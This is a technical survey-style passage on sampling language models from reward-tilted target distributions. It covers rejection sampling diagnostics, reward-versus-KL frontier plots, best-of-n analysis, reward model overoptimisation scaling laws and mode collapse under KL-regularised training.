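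Eikema and colleagues prove that the TVD between this output and the target is at most the target's probability on texts with weights above M. Capping can only lower scores, so Z_M is no larger than Z, and dividing by Z_M gives every text below the cutoff at least its target probability. Only texts above the cutoff can fall short of theirs. The TVD equals their total shortfall, which cannot exceed their total probability under the target.

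With the concentrated model as proposal, four cutoffs give these results:

| Cutoff M | Acceptance rate | Target probability above the cutoff | TVD of output | Forward KL to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 0.72 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 5% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the output gets closer to the target as the acceptance rate falls. In the previous table, where each proposal had its own exact bound, proposals closer to the target had higher acceptance rates. A high acceptance rate quoted without its cutoff could therefore reflect either a proposal close to the target or an output far from it.

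When the cutoff M equals Z, the acceptance rate measures the proposal's fidelity directly. The acceptance probability is then min(1, p(x)/q(x)), and its average over the proposal's texts is exactly 1 minus the TVD between proposal and target. The rate is 75 per cent for the base model, 90 per cent for the close model and 28 per cent for the concentrated one. But this requires a good estimate of Z, because an estimate that is too low makes the proposal look better than it is.

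### Curves of distance against acceptance rate

For each proposal distribution, Eikema and colleagues plot the output's TVD from the target against the acceptance rate as the cutoff rises. In one demonstration, the target is a Poisson distribution with mean 11 and the proposal is a Poisson distribution with mean 10. Exact rejection sampling is impossible here because the weights have no upper bound. Quasi-rejection sampling still reached a TVD below 0.0001 while accepting a quarter of the proposed samples.

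The first text experiment used the "Wikileaks" filter from the first section. Plain GPT-2 gives exact samples with M = 1, but very few of its texts pass. The other proposals were GPT-2 with one of five prompts about Wikileaks, and a model trained with DPG, the method that reduces forward KL. For each of these, TVD starts at the proposal's own value, before any rejection, and falls as the sampler becomes stricter. Some prompts worked much better than others, but the trained model did best, reaching a very low TVD at a higher acceptance rate than filtering plain GPT-2 allows.

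A second experiment shows how much one can miss by checking the constraints. In the target distribution, all biographies are about scientists and half are about women. Of the biographies written by the DPG model used as the proposal, 69.0 per cent were about scientists and 27.3 per cent were about women.

| | Scientists | Women | TVD to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% acceptance rate | 99.7% | 44.8% | 0.27 |
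| 0.1% acceptance rate | 99.8% | 49.5% | near 0 |

At a 10 per cent acceptance rate, the sampler nearly met both constraints. Based only on the shares of scientists and women, its TVD from the target could have been as low as 0.05, but the estimated TVD was 0.27. Most of the difference came from which biographies the sampler chose within these groups.

The same acceptance rate can also correspond to very different distances from the target. In a third experiment, the target was GPT-2 restricted to paraphrases of a given sentence, and the proposal was a system that translated the sentence into German and back. At an acceptance rate of one in 100,000, the TVD was 0.20 for one sentence, 0.42 for another and close to zero for a third.

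Eikema and colleagues present these distance estimates as an advantage over other samplers, many of which offer no comparable diagnostic. But the estimates are importance-sampling averages over texts sampled from the proposal, so the estimated distance can fall to zero even if the proposal misses part of the target.

The number of samples also limits how much of each curve is informative. Once M exceeds the largest weight in a sample of N texts, the estimated TVD is exactly zero, whatever the true value. This happens by the time the estimated acceptance rate falls below 1/N. The text experiments used a million samples per proposal, so at an acceptance rate of one in 100,000, each estimate is based on the equivalent of about ten accepted texts. This makes the near-zero value for the third sentence weak evidence.

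They also drew 50,000 texts with the sampler, and the shares of texts with the desired features closely matched the predictions. This confirms the arithmetic, but the predictions and the new texts came from the same proposal, so they would have the same gaps. Exact samples from plain GPT-2 could provide an independent check for the Wikileaks filter.

### The cost of truncating the weights

The bound on TVD counts all of the target's probability on texts above the cutoff, although the sampler still produces those texts some of the time. Huang and colleagues use a sharper measure that counts only the part that the cutoff removes. Let m = M/Z, so that m is the cutoff on the ratio p(x)/q(x). The truncation loss is

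E_m = Σ max(0, p(x) − m q(x)).

They call this loss the E_M-divergence, where their M is m here. With the concentrated model and M = 25, m is 12.5. Answers A, B and D each have a target probability of 0.25, of which at most 12.5 × 0.01 = 0.125 can be kept, so the total loss is 3 × 0.125 = 0.375. The TVD of the output is 0.15, and the cruder bound was 0.75.

In this notation the acceptance rate is (1 − E_m)/m. A low rate can come from a high cutoff, a large loss or both, so the rate alone does not determine the loss.

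In practice a sampler also has to stop, so the version that Huang and colleagues analyse makes up to N proposals and, if it rejects them all, outputs one more without testing it. Its TVD from the target is at most E_m plus the probability that all N proposals are rejected. That probability is at most exp(−N(1 − E_m)/m). If we choose m so that E_m = ε, about m log(1/ε) proposals keep the total error near ε, as in the earlier result on approximate sampling. To bring the probability of rejecting every proposal below 1 per cent, exact rejection sampling needs 7 proposals from the base model (m = 2) and 113 from the concentrated model (m = 25).

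Extra proposals reduce only the risk of failure. The truncation loss stays the same until we raise the cutoff, and this can be expensive. In an earlier example, a tenth of the target's probability was on texts with log(p(x)/q(x)) = 10, and the proposal matched the target well elsewhere. Truncation there gives these results:

| Cutoff m | Acceptance rate | TVD of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 |
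| 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.095 |
| 22,000 | 0.005% | about 0 |

The sampler with a 90 per cent acceptance rate almost never produces the texts that make up a tenth of the target's output. Raising the cutoff until the sampler is a thousand times slower barely helps, because the missing texts are still far above the cutoff. The low cutoff is the better choice for someone who can tolerate a TVD of 0.10, since it saves computation, but only a cutoff near 22,000 is enough for someone who cares about the missing tenth.

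Huang and colleagues argue for a different target, partly because the number of samples needed for the exponential tilt can grow exponentially with R_max/β. They replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, so a text's ideal weight grows linearly with its reward, with a floor of zero. The largest ratio is then about R_max/β. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 10, compared with up to 22,000 for the exponential tilt. But this method samples from a different distribution, so it doesn't make the original target any easier to sample.

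### Pass rates

People usually apply a pass/fail filter by discarding the texts that fail and keeping the rest. This is quasi-rejection sampling in the limit of a very low cutoff, where every passing text is accepted, so the acceptance rate is the model's pass rate.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove an exact relation between this rate and the distance from the filtered target. Let A be the pass rate of the trained model π, and let π′ be the model after filtering, so that π′(x) = π(x)/A for every passing text. The target p contains only passing texts, and for each of them

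log(p(x)/π(x)) = log(p(x)/π′(x)) − log A.

Averaging over the target gives

KL(p‖π) = KL(p‖π′) − log A.

The second term, −log A, comes from the model's failures. The first term is the distortion that remains after we discard them. If the model is the base model, filtering gives the target exactly, so the distortion is zero.

Suppose a filter passes only C and D, and the base model gives them equal probability. The target is then half C and half D.

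| Model | Pass rate | −log of pass rate | Distortion | Forward KL | Acceptance rate, exact sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 25% | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 25% |
| Close | 40% | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 40% |
| Concentrated | 98% | 0.02 | 1.60 | 1.62 | 2% |

The concentrated model passes almost every time but is farther from the target than the base model, which fails three times out of four. The concentrated model is 1.62 nats from the target, and 1.60 of those are distortion, because it writes C 97 times as often as D. Filtering cannot correct this, but exact rejection sampling can by discarding nearly all the C answers, which lowers the acceptance rate from 98 to 2 per cent. The filter's pass rate and the exact sampler's acceptance rate agree for the base and close models because neither model has any distortion to correct.

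Neither term can be negative, so a low pass rate proves that a model is far from the target, but a high pass rate puts no limit on the distance. If the concentrated model wrote D with probability 0.0001 and moved the rest of D's probability to C, it would still pass 98 per cent of the time, but its forward KL would rise to 3.92.

### Tests of GUARD

Kim and colleagues use the relation to design a method called GUARD, which trains a model towards the filtered target and then discards any outputs that still fail the filter. Reducing KL(p‖π) during training makes both terms small, so the sampler becomes faster and more faithful.

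Training alone is not enough to match the filtered target, because it never brings the probability of failing texts to zero. For some base models and filters, no efficient token-by-token model can equal the filtered target if P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The proof uses a base model that writes a logic problem followed by a proposed solution, and a filter that checks the solution. A model that matched the target would give a problem positive probability only if the problem had a solution, so one could use the model to decide quickly whether any such problem is solvable.

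The first experiment used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, to write 30 tokens that had to contain "amazing". About one text in 435 passed, so the base model's forward KL was 6.07 nats. Kim and colleagues compared four ways to obtain a better proposal:

- **Prompting** asked the model to include the word.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trained on base-model texts that had passed the filter.
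- **DPG** trained on the model's own samples with importance weights, so it had more passing texts to learn from as it improved.
- **Warm-start DPG** first trained on passing texts from the prompted model, then continued with DPG.

Prompting achieved a high pass rate without training, but its filtered texts were far from the target. They mostly put "amazing" near the beginning, while in the target the word was spread fairly evenly. Supervised fine-tuning reached a plateau because 800,000 draws from the base model yield only about 1,800 training texts. Warm-start DPG gave the best results, and for every fine-tuned model, some warm-start model had both a higher pass rate and less distortion. The prompt's bias evidently did not hinder training when the prompt was used only to start it.

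GUARD's reported pass rate was 41.6 per cent, about 180 times the base model's, and the distortion was 0.63 nats. If both figures describe the same trained model, its forward KL was 0.88 + 0.63 = 1.51 nats. Training would then have removed about three quarters of the base model's forward KL, and two fifths of the remainder would be distortion that filtering cannot remove.

Kim and colleagues also tested a sampler that lets Gemma write 29 tokens and, if "amazing" has not appeared, forces it as the last one. Every text passes, but the forward KL was 6.06 nats, almost the same as the untrained base model's 6.07. Forcing the last token doesn't change how often the word appears earlier, so the sampler still writes texts with an earlier "amazing" 435 times too rarely, just as the base model does. Because all its texts pass, the forced sampler's divergence comes entirely from distortion among passing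 texts, rather than from failures as in the base model.

In the second experiment, the model had to write happy endings for stories with a negative opening. The base model was a GPT-2 trained on short stories, and a text passed if a classifier gave its last sentence a positive score above 0.98. GUARD raised the pass rate from 0.5 to 30.6 per cent. As before, DPG stayed closer to the target than fine-tuning did, and prompting distorted the distribution heavily. The prompted stories tended to turn positive too early. The experiment used only five openings, so the exact figures may not carry over to other stories.

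The distortion estimates in both experiments are more trustworthy than estimates based on the trained model's own samples, because they use exact samples from the target. Kim and colleagues drew about a million texts from the base model and kept those that passed, which left about 2,300 in the first experiment and 5,000 in the second. They averaged log(a(x)/π(x)) over these samples and corrected for the two pass rates:

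KL(p‖π′) = E_p[log(a(x)/π(x))] − log(Z/A).

The method is practical when one in a few hundred base-model texts passes. If only one in a billion passed, a million draws would probably contain no target samples, and the trained model's pass rate would be the only term still easy to measure.

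## What does a plot of reward against distance from the base model show?

Researchers usually compare methods of feedback training on a plot that requires neither Z nor samples from the target. Each trained model is a point, with its distance from the base model, KL(π‖a), on the horizontal axis and its mean reward on the vertical axis. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain that a small KL suggests the model has kept most of the base model's abilities, so the best method gains the most reward with the smallest KL. We can also read the distance to the target off the plot by drawing one straight line.

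### The highest possible curve

For each distance from the base model there is a maximum mean reward, and the tilted targets reach it. If some model were as far from the base as the target but had a higher mean reward, it would beat the target on the penalised objective J, which is impossible because the target maximises J. Lowering β from infinity towards zero traces out the whole curve. In the four-answer example it passes through these points:

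| β of the target | KL to base | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the base model) | 0 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| Near 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Its slope at each target equals that target's β, the extra reward per additional nat of distance at that point. The curve ends where the target puts half its probability on C and half on D, because the reward there is 1.39, the highest any distribution can have.

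The concentrated model, at (1.89, 1.37), lies to the right of the end of the curve because it is farther from the base model than any target. A target with the same mean reward would be only 1.25 nats from the base model.

### Reading the distance to the target

The first section showed that J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖p). Since J is the mean reward minus β KL(π‖a), the height of a model's point is

E_π[r(x)] = β log Z + β KL(π‖a) − β KL(π‖p).

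The first two terms describe a straight line with slope β that meets the vertical axis at β log Z. This line touches the curve at the target. Every other model lies below it, by exactly β times its reverse KL to the target. For β = 1 the line is 0.69 + KL(π‖a), and the vertical gap is the reverse KL itself (up to rounding):

| Model | KL to base | Mean reward | Height of line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
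| Base | 0 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Target | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Close | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Concentrated | 1.89 | 1.37 | 2.58 | 1.22 |

The concentrated model has a higher reward than anything else on the plot except the very end of the curve, but the curve is much higher at the same distance from the base model.

The plot also shows how models rank by J, which doesn't require Z. A line of slope β through a model's point crosses the vertical axis at that model's J, so the model whose line crosses highest is closest to the target. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) compares methods by J for this reason.

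The ranking depends on β. At β = 1, the base model is closer to the target than the concentrated model. At β = 0.25, the concentrated model is closer, with a reverse KL of 0.66 compared with 2.15 for the base model, because the target now also puts most of its probability on C and D. The order changes at β ≈ 0.45, the slope of the line through the two points.

If training used no penalty, there is no obvious β to choose, but the horizontal gap to the curve still measures how far the model is from the closest tilted target. When a tilted target has the same mean reward as the model, the model's reverse KL to it equals the model's distance from the base minus the target's. No other β gives a smaller reverse KL. The concentrated model's gap is 1.89 − 1.25 = 0.64, so it is at least 0.64 nats from every tilted target. The close model's smallest distance is 0.004 nats, at β ≈ 1.44.

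These readings require measuring distance from the base model that defines the target. Some recent methods change that model during training. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, use the same identity to train a "teacher" version of a model that sees written feedback, but they reset the reference to the current model before each update, which defines a new target. If every round matched its target exactly, two rounds at β = 1 would multiply the base model's probabilities by exp(2r), which gives the original target for β = 0.5. Repeated rounds with a mild tilt can therefore produce a strong one, and measuring distance only from the latest reference would hide this.

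### Where best-of-n selection falls

Best-of-n selection draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It involves no training, but the answers it returns have a definite distribution, so it can go on the plot. Many papers calculate its distance from the base model as

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However large n becomes, selection can at most return the better answer every time, which is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the base model, while the formula grows without limit.

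The same happens in the four-answer example, if we break ties between C and D at random:

| n | True KL to base | Formula | Mean reward | KL of the target with that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.33 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.33 |

Best-of-16 lies almost exactly on the curve. The formula would put it at (1.84, 1.38), next to the concentrated model, and make a nearly faithful sampler appear to match none of the targets.

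The formula's error is small when no single answer is likely. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely answer. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The error becomes large when n is big enough for the best answer to appear several times among the samples, which may happen when answers are a single word or number. Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses the base model's probability for the selected answer. The estimate never exceeds the formula's value, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support their conjecture that its average never falls below the true value.

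Their proof assumes that no two answers have the same reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the upper bound to rewards with ties, and shows that the formula is exact when rewards vary continuously and no two answers share one. Ties matter for pass/fail rewards even if each text is extremely unlikely. With a pass rate of one quarter and random tie-breaking, best-of-n is at most log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats from the base model for any n, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

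Mroueh also bounds the reverse KL from best-of-n to the tilted target that lies log n nats from the base. The bound contains a factor 1/√n, which shrinks as n grows, but it also contains exp(2R/β), which grows because β falls as the distance increases. Here the rewards lie between −R and R. For n = 2 in the four-answer example, the bound is about 70 nats, while the true value is 0.32. The bound is therefore little use as a measurement, although the table shows that best-of-n can be very close to some target.

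### How much reward a given distance can buy

Experiments often find that reward grows roughly as the square root of KL(π‖a). Mroueh explains this as a mathematical limit. If the base model's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then no model at distance K can gain more than

σ√(2K)

over the base model's mean reward. The limit depends on the reward distribution under the base model, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. In the four-answer example, the rewards span 1.39, which allows σ = 0.69. At K = 0.17 the limit is 0.41, and the target gains 0.35.

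Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the limit with an exact value. The gain from the base model to the target is

β [KL(p‖a) + KL(a‖p)].

The tangent line starts β KL(a‖p) above the base model's reward and rises by another β KL(p‖a) to reach the target. In the example, both divergences round to 0.17, and their sum is the reward gain of 0.35.

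If the base model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the target gains σ²/β in reward at a distance of K = σ²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly σ√(2K). For other rewards with light tails, the square root is still a valid upper limit, but the true curve can lie below it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that their result disproves the square-root scaling.

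The case where rewards are normally distributed also helps explain why best-of-n does so well. Based on the standard values for the expected maximum of n normal draws, best-of-n achieves about 91 per cent of the greatest possible gain in reward at the same distance from the base model for n = 2, 93 per cent for n = 100 and 94 per cent for n = 1,000.

### Frontiers measured in practice

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the whole curve from base-model samples, without training a model. They weighted each sampled answer by exp(r/β), as in the importance-sampling estimates above, and calculated the target's mean reward and its distance from the base for values of β between 0.01 and 10. Pythia-1B, a small open model, summarised Reddit posts, and the larger Zephyr-7B answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.

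Best-of-n lay on or near the estimated curve at every n up to 10,000. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, were well below it at every distance tested, even though the comparison used the best run from an extensive search over training settings. By the tangent-line reading, their outputs were much farther from the corresponding targets. But the curve allows any distribution over texts, including ones that a network generating text token by token may be unable to represent, so better training might not close the whole gap.

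The right-hand end of the estimated curve needs more caution. They used 10,000 samples per prompt and report that 1,000 are enough for most values of β, but convergence is slow when β is small. An estimate from 10,000 samples cannot put the target more than log 10,000 = 9.2 nats from the base or give it a mean reward above that of the best sample. Best-of-10,000 is also limited to the best of 10,000 samples, so its agreement with the curve at that end is weak evidence that it is near the true limit.

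Most published frontiers compare methods with each other and leave out the theoretical curve. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty for PPO and for a new method, and found very similar trade-offs on two datasets, with differences that seemed to be mostly noise. Both methods could be close to the theoretical limit or equally far below it. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that its method, DAR, achieves more reward for less KL than its rivals on three datasets. But DAR penalises distance from a blend of the initial and current models, and the plot uses that blended KL for DAR. Its horizontal positions therefore aren't directly comparable with those of the other methods, and the plot alone doesn't establish that DAR's models are closer to any tilted target.

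In an earlier study, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch with feedback, so there was no base model to measure from. They instead plotted how often each model broke a preference against its KL divergence from GPT-3, which they used as a stand-in for general capability. The preferences concerned toxic language, personal information and the style of Python code.

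Their best method, conditional training, marked each passage of the training data as good or bad, then prompted the model with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011, and the model stayed closer to GPT-3 on the toxicity task than models trained with the other feedback methods. Filtering out bad documents reduced violations nearly as much, and more on the coding task, but the resulting models diverged most from GPT-3 on two of the three tasks.

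This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual one. Korbak and colleagues averaged log(GPT-3's probability / the model's probability) over 4,096 texts written by GPT-3, so the value rose sharply if a model had stopped producing some of the text that GPT-3 writes. They found that the measure detected repetition and loss of variety, but they caution that it favours models trained in the same way as GPT-3 and can penalise changes that do not affect performance on other tasks. They also scored toxicity on text generated with top-p sampling at a reduced temperature but computed the KL from the model's unmodified probabilities, so each point combines measurements of two different distributions. The plot is evidence about a trade-off between satisfying preferences and staying similar to GPT-3. It has no curve for the tilted target, so it does not show how closely a model matches that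 target.

### When the reward is wrong

So far the vertical axis has been the reward that defines the target, which may differ from what people want. Suppose that C and D in the four-answer example have a true reward of zero and the reward model scored them too high. The mean true reward is then 0.17 for the base model and, for the tilted targets, 0.18 at β = 2, 0.17 at β = 1 and 0.13 at β = 0.5. It falls to zero as the tilt grows, even though each of these distributions has a distance of zero from its own target.

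An unfaithful model may do better or worse than the target by luck. If only D is overrated, the concentrated model has a true mean reward of 1.35 because it nearly always writes C, while the target's is 0.52. If only C is overrated, the concentrated model's true mean reward is 0.02 and the target's is still 0.52. The model's position on the plot and its distance from the target are the same in both cases.

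Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and plotted both rewards against KL(π‖a). The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

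With d = √KL(π‖a), the gold reward gain closely followed

d(α − γd) for best-of-n, and d(α − γ log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and γ are constants fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2γ) and the second at d = exp(α/γ − 1). The best-of-n formula passed a genuine test: Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies delayed and raised the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

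Reinforcement learning moved much farther from the base model than best-of-n did for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how strongly two methods have optimised, since a model can change in ways unrelated to reward. KL is still useful for comparing fidelity because, as the horizontal reading above shows, if two models have the same mean proxy reward, the one with the larger KL from the base model also has a larger reverse KL to the matching tilted target, by the same amount.

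Their test of the KL penalty shows that models can get closer to the proxy's target without doing measurably better on the true reward. At each distance from the base, adding the penalty raised the proxy reward, bringing the models closer to the proxy's curve, but did not measurably improve the gold reward. In their experiments, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, though they suspected that this result was sensitive to the training settings.

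Monteiro Paes and colleagues show why a small β is risky here. If the reward model overrates a text by e, the target multiplies that text's weight by an extra exp(e/β). For an error of 0.5, the factor is 1.6 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1. They also prove that averaging many reward models shrinks the problem toward zero, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, but only if the models' errors average out to zero, so any bias they share remains.

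In Huang and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n kept finding answers that the reward model rated more highly, while the share of correct answers eventually fell. They also prove that any method that selects answers using an imperfect reward model can, in the worst case, fall short of some better distribution's true reward by at least ε√C/4. ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. C is the average ratio of a text's probability under the better distribution to its probability under the base model, taken over texts drawn from the better distribution. If ε is 0.05 and C is 1,000, the shortfall can reach about 0.40 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. A reward model that is accurate on typical answers can therefore be unreliable on the rare ones that a strong tilt favours.

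More preference data allows a stronger tilt, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simple model with normally distributed rewards that the true gain is at most the smaller of σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log(1 + 2m)), where m is the number of comparisons that bear on a given prompt. The second limit holds because m comparisons cover at most 2m answers, and the best of 2m normal draws grows only as √(log 2m). Moving more than about log m nats from the base therefore brings no further gain.

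They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, the plain logarithm 99.0 per cent, and a straight line 57 per cent. These results clearly rule out fast growth but don't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms for this proxy. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better than the plain logarithm.

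Aouad and colleagues obtained almost the same results when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 base-model answers to each of 128 prompts. They did no training, so imperfect optimisation cannot explain the limit on gold reward. Their theory predicts a plateau once the comparison data are exhausted. It does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, because the proxy in the proof makes the best possible use of the comparisons and has no information about the remaining answers. A decline requires a proxy that gives some of those answers falsely high scores.

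### Different models at the same point

Even with a correct reward, the plot determines only the reverse KL. Two models can occupy the same point and differ completely in forward KL. Consider a model that never gives answer A and splits its probability evenly among the other three, and another that gives A to D probabilities of 0.08, 0.17, 0.60 and 0.15:

| Model | KL to base | Mean reward | Reverse KL, β = 1 | Forward KL, β = 1 |
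|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives A | 0.75 | 1.16 | 0.29 | Infinite |
| Gives all four | 0.76 | 1.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The target gives A a quarter of the time, and the first model has lost it entirely. On the plot the two models are practically indistinguishable. Losing A moves a model only 0.29 below the tangent line, which is less than a quarter of the concentrated model's gap. (The next section describes experiments in which training causes losses of this kind, and a later one covers plots with diversity on one axis.)

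Averaging over prompts also hides how the mismatch varies between them. Each prompt has its own curve, and a published point is usually an average over many prompts. If β is the same for every prompt, the identity still holds for averages, so the vertical gap is β times the average reverse KL. A model that matches the target on 99 prompts and is 10 nats away on the hundredth has the same average, 0.1 nats, as a model that is 0.1 nats away on every prompt.

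The average can also make a model look worse than it is. For example, two prompts might have normally distributed rewards with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. A method that moves the same distance K from the base on both prompts can match a tilted target exactly on each, and so lie on each prompt's own curve, with an average gain of 1.41√K. Using a single β for both prompts would move the model farther on the prompt where rewards vary more, and gain 1.58√K for the same average distance. The first method therefore lies about 11 per cent below the averaged curve. Best-of-n with a fixed n can be underrated in this way, because its distance from the base is nearly the same for every prompt with long, varied answers. Plotting the prompts separately would show that the gap comes from using a different β on each one.

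## Why can a model with near-perfect reward be far from the target?

Many distributions can earn almost the maximum reward, and the target is only one of them. Which one a model reaches depends on the training objective, what the network can represent and the path the optimiser takes. A narrow model may also match the target, if the reward and β define a narrow one. These causes look alike in the model's outputs but need different remedies.

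### Reward alone does not choose among perfect models

Suppose a filter in the four-answer example passes B, C and D, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Any model that never answers A then has a perfect mean reward. The filtered target, which gives B half the time and C and D a quarter of the time each, scores the same as a model that always answers D. Dymetman shows that for any pass/fail reward with at least two passing texts, infinitely many distributions reach the maximum mean reward, and the objective does not favour the one that keeps the base model's proportions.

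The learning rule makes the choice instead. Suppose the model has one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer, and training follows the exact gradient of the mean reward. Each logit then rises at a rate of π(x) times the difference between the answer's reward and the mean reward. Common passing answers therefore grow faster than rare ones. Starting from the base model, the equations can be solved exactly:

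| Pass rate | B | C | D | Ratio of B to C | TVD to filtered target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (base) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 3.4 | 0.17 |
| 99% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8.2 | 0.31 |
| 99.9% | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 23 | 0.42 |

The model is closest to the target partway through training, then moves away from it as it gains the last few points of reward. This happens even though the calculation has no sampling noise and the model can represent the target perfectly.

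Suppose each update instead multiplies every answer's probability by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, and then normalises. B then stays exactly twice as likely as C. After T updates the model equals the tilted target for β = 1/(ηT), even though the objective contained no penalty.

In an early demonstration with a real language model, Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the constraint reward alone and compared it with their own method. The reward-only model soon satisfied the constraint almost every time, but it moved far from the original GPT-2 and its texts lost their variety. Their own method, which aimed at the filtered distribution, satisfied the constraint less often but kept more of the range of texts GPT-2 could write.

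*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective itself. According to the paper, the log ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes changes linearly over time under idealised learning dynamics. The multiplicative rule above does the same. Each update changes the log ratio by η times the difference in reward, so a text with only slightly higher reward eventually takes all the probability. On this view, a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it and needs careful tuning.

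This explains collapse well among texts with similar but unequal rewards. When the rewards are exactly equal, as they are among passing texts, the multiplicative rule doesn't change the ratio, so the collapse must have another cause, such as the bias towards common answers in the table.

The proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that the trained model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With the original rewards of the four-answer example, the answers' probabilities become 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. This prevents collapse but doesn't match the tilted target p, because the model never produces A, which has probability 1/4 under p.

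### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what the model would look like if training succeeded completely. They call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward texts have a high probability, and argue that with common settings the target itself fails this test. Their main tool is the ratio between two texts under the target:

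log(p(x)/p(x′)) = log(a(x)/a(x′)) + (r(x) − r(x′))/β.

If two texts are equally likely under the base model but differ in reward by 0.1, then with β = 0.001, a value in common use, the better one is e^100 times as likely under the target. Equally rewarded texts keep the base model's ratio, as the first section showed, so a correct answer that starts out 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer at every β. When both reward and base probability differ, exactly one value of β makes the two texts equally likely:

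β = (r(x) − r(x′)) / (log a(x′) − log a(x)).

In one of their simulations, the two best regions have rewards of 1.0 and 0.75 and base log-probabilities of −5.95 and −4.05. The target gives these regions equal probability at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13, and the optimised model switched from favouring one to favouring the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. In the four-answer example, any two answers with different rewards have equal target probability at β = 1, which is why that target is uniform.

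People often blame narrow models on the direction of the KL penalty, because reverse KL has a reputation for seeking single modes and forward KL for covering them all. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this reputation comes from approximating distributions too complex for the model. If the model is flexible enough, minimising either direction leads to the target. Reversing the penalty, from KL(π‖a) to KL(a‖π), does something else. It changes the target to

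βa(x)/(Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This target also preserves the base model's ratios among equally rewarded texts, and it also narrows as β shrinks. They conclude that coverage depends mainly on β and on the sizes of the rewards and base probabilities.

The direction of the penalty still matters for the texts that lose probability. At β = 0.1 in the four-answer example, the usual penalty gives A a probability of about two in a million and B one in a thousand, while the reversed penalty gives each about 3.5 per cent. Both targets put most of the probability on C and D, but the usual penalty practically eliminates A.

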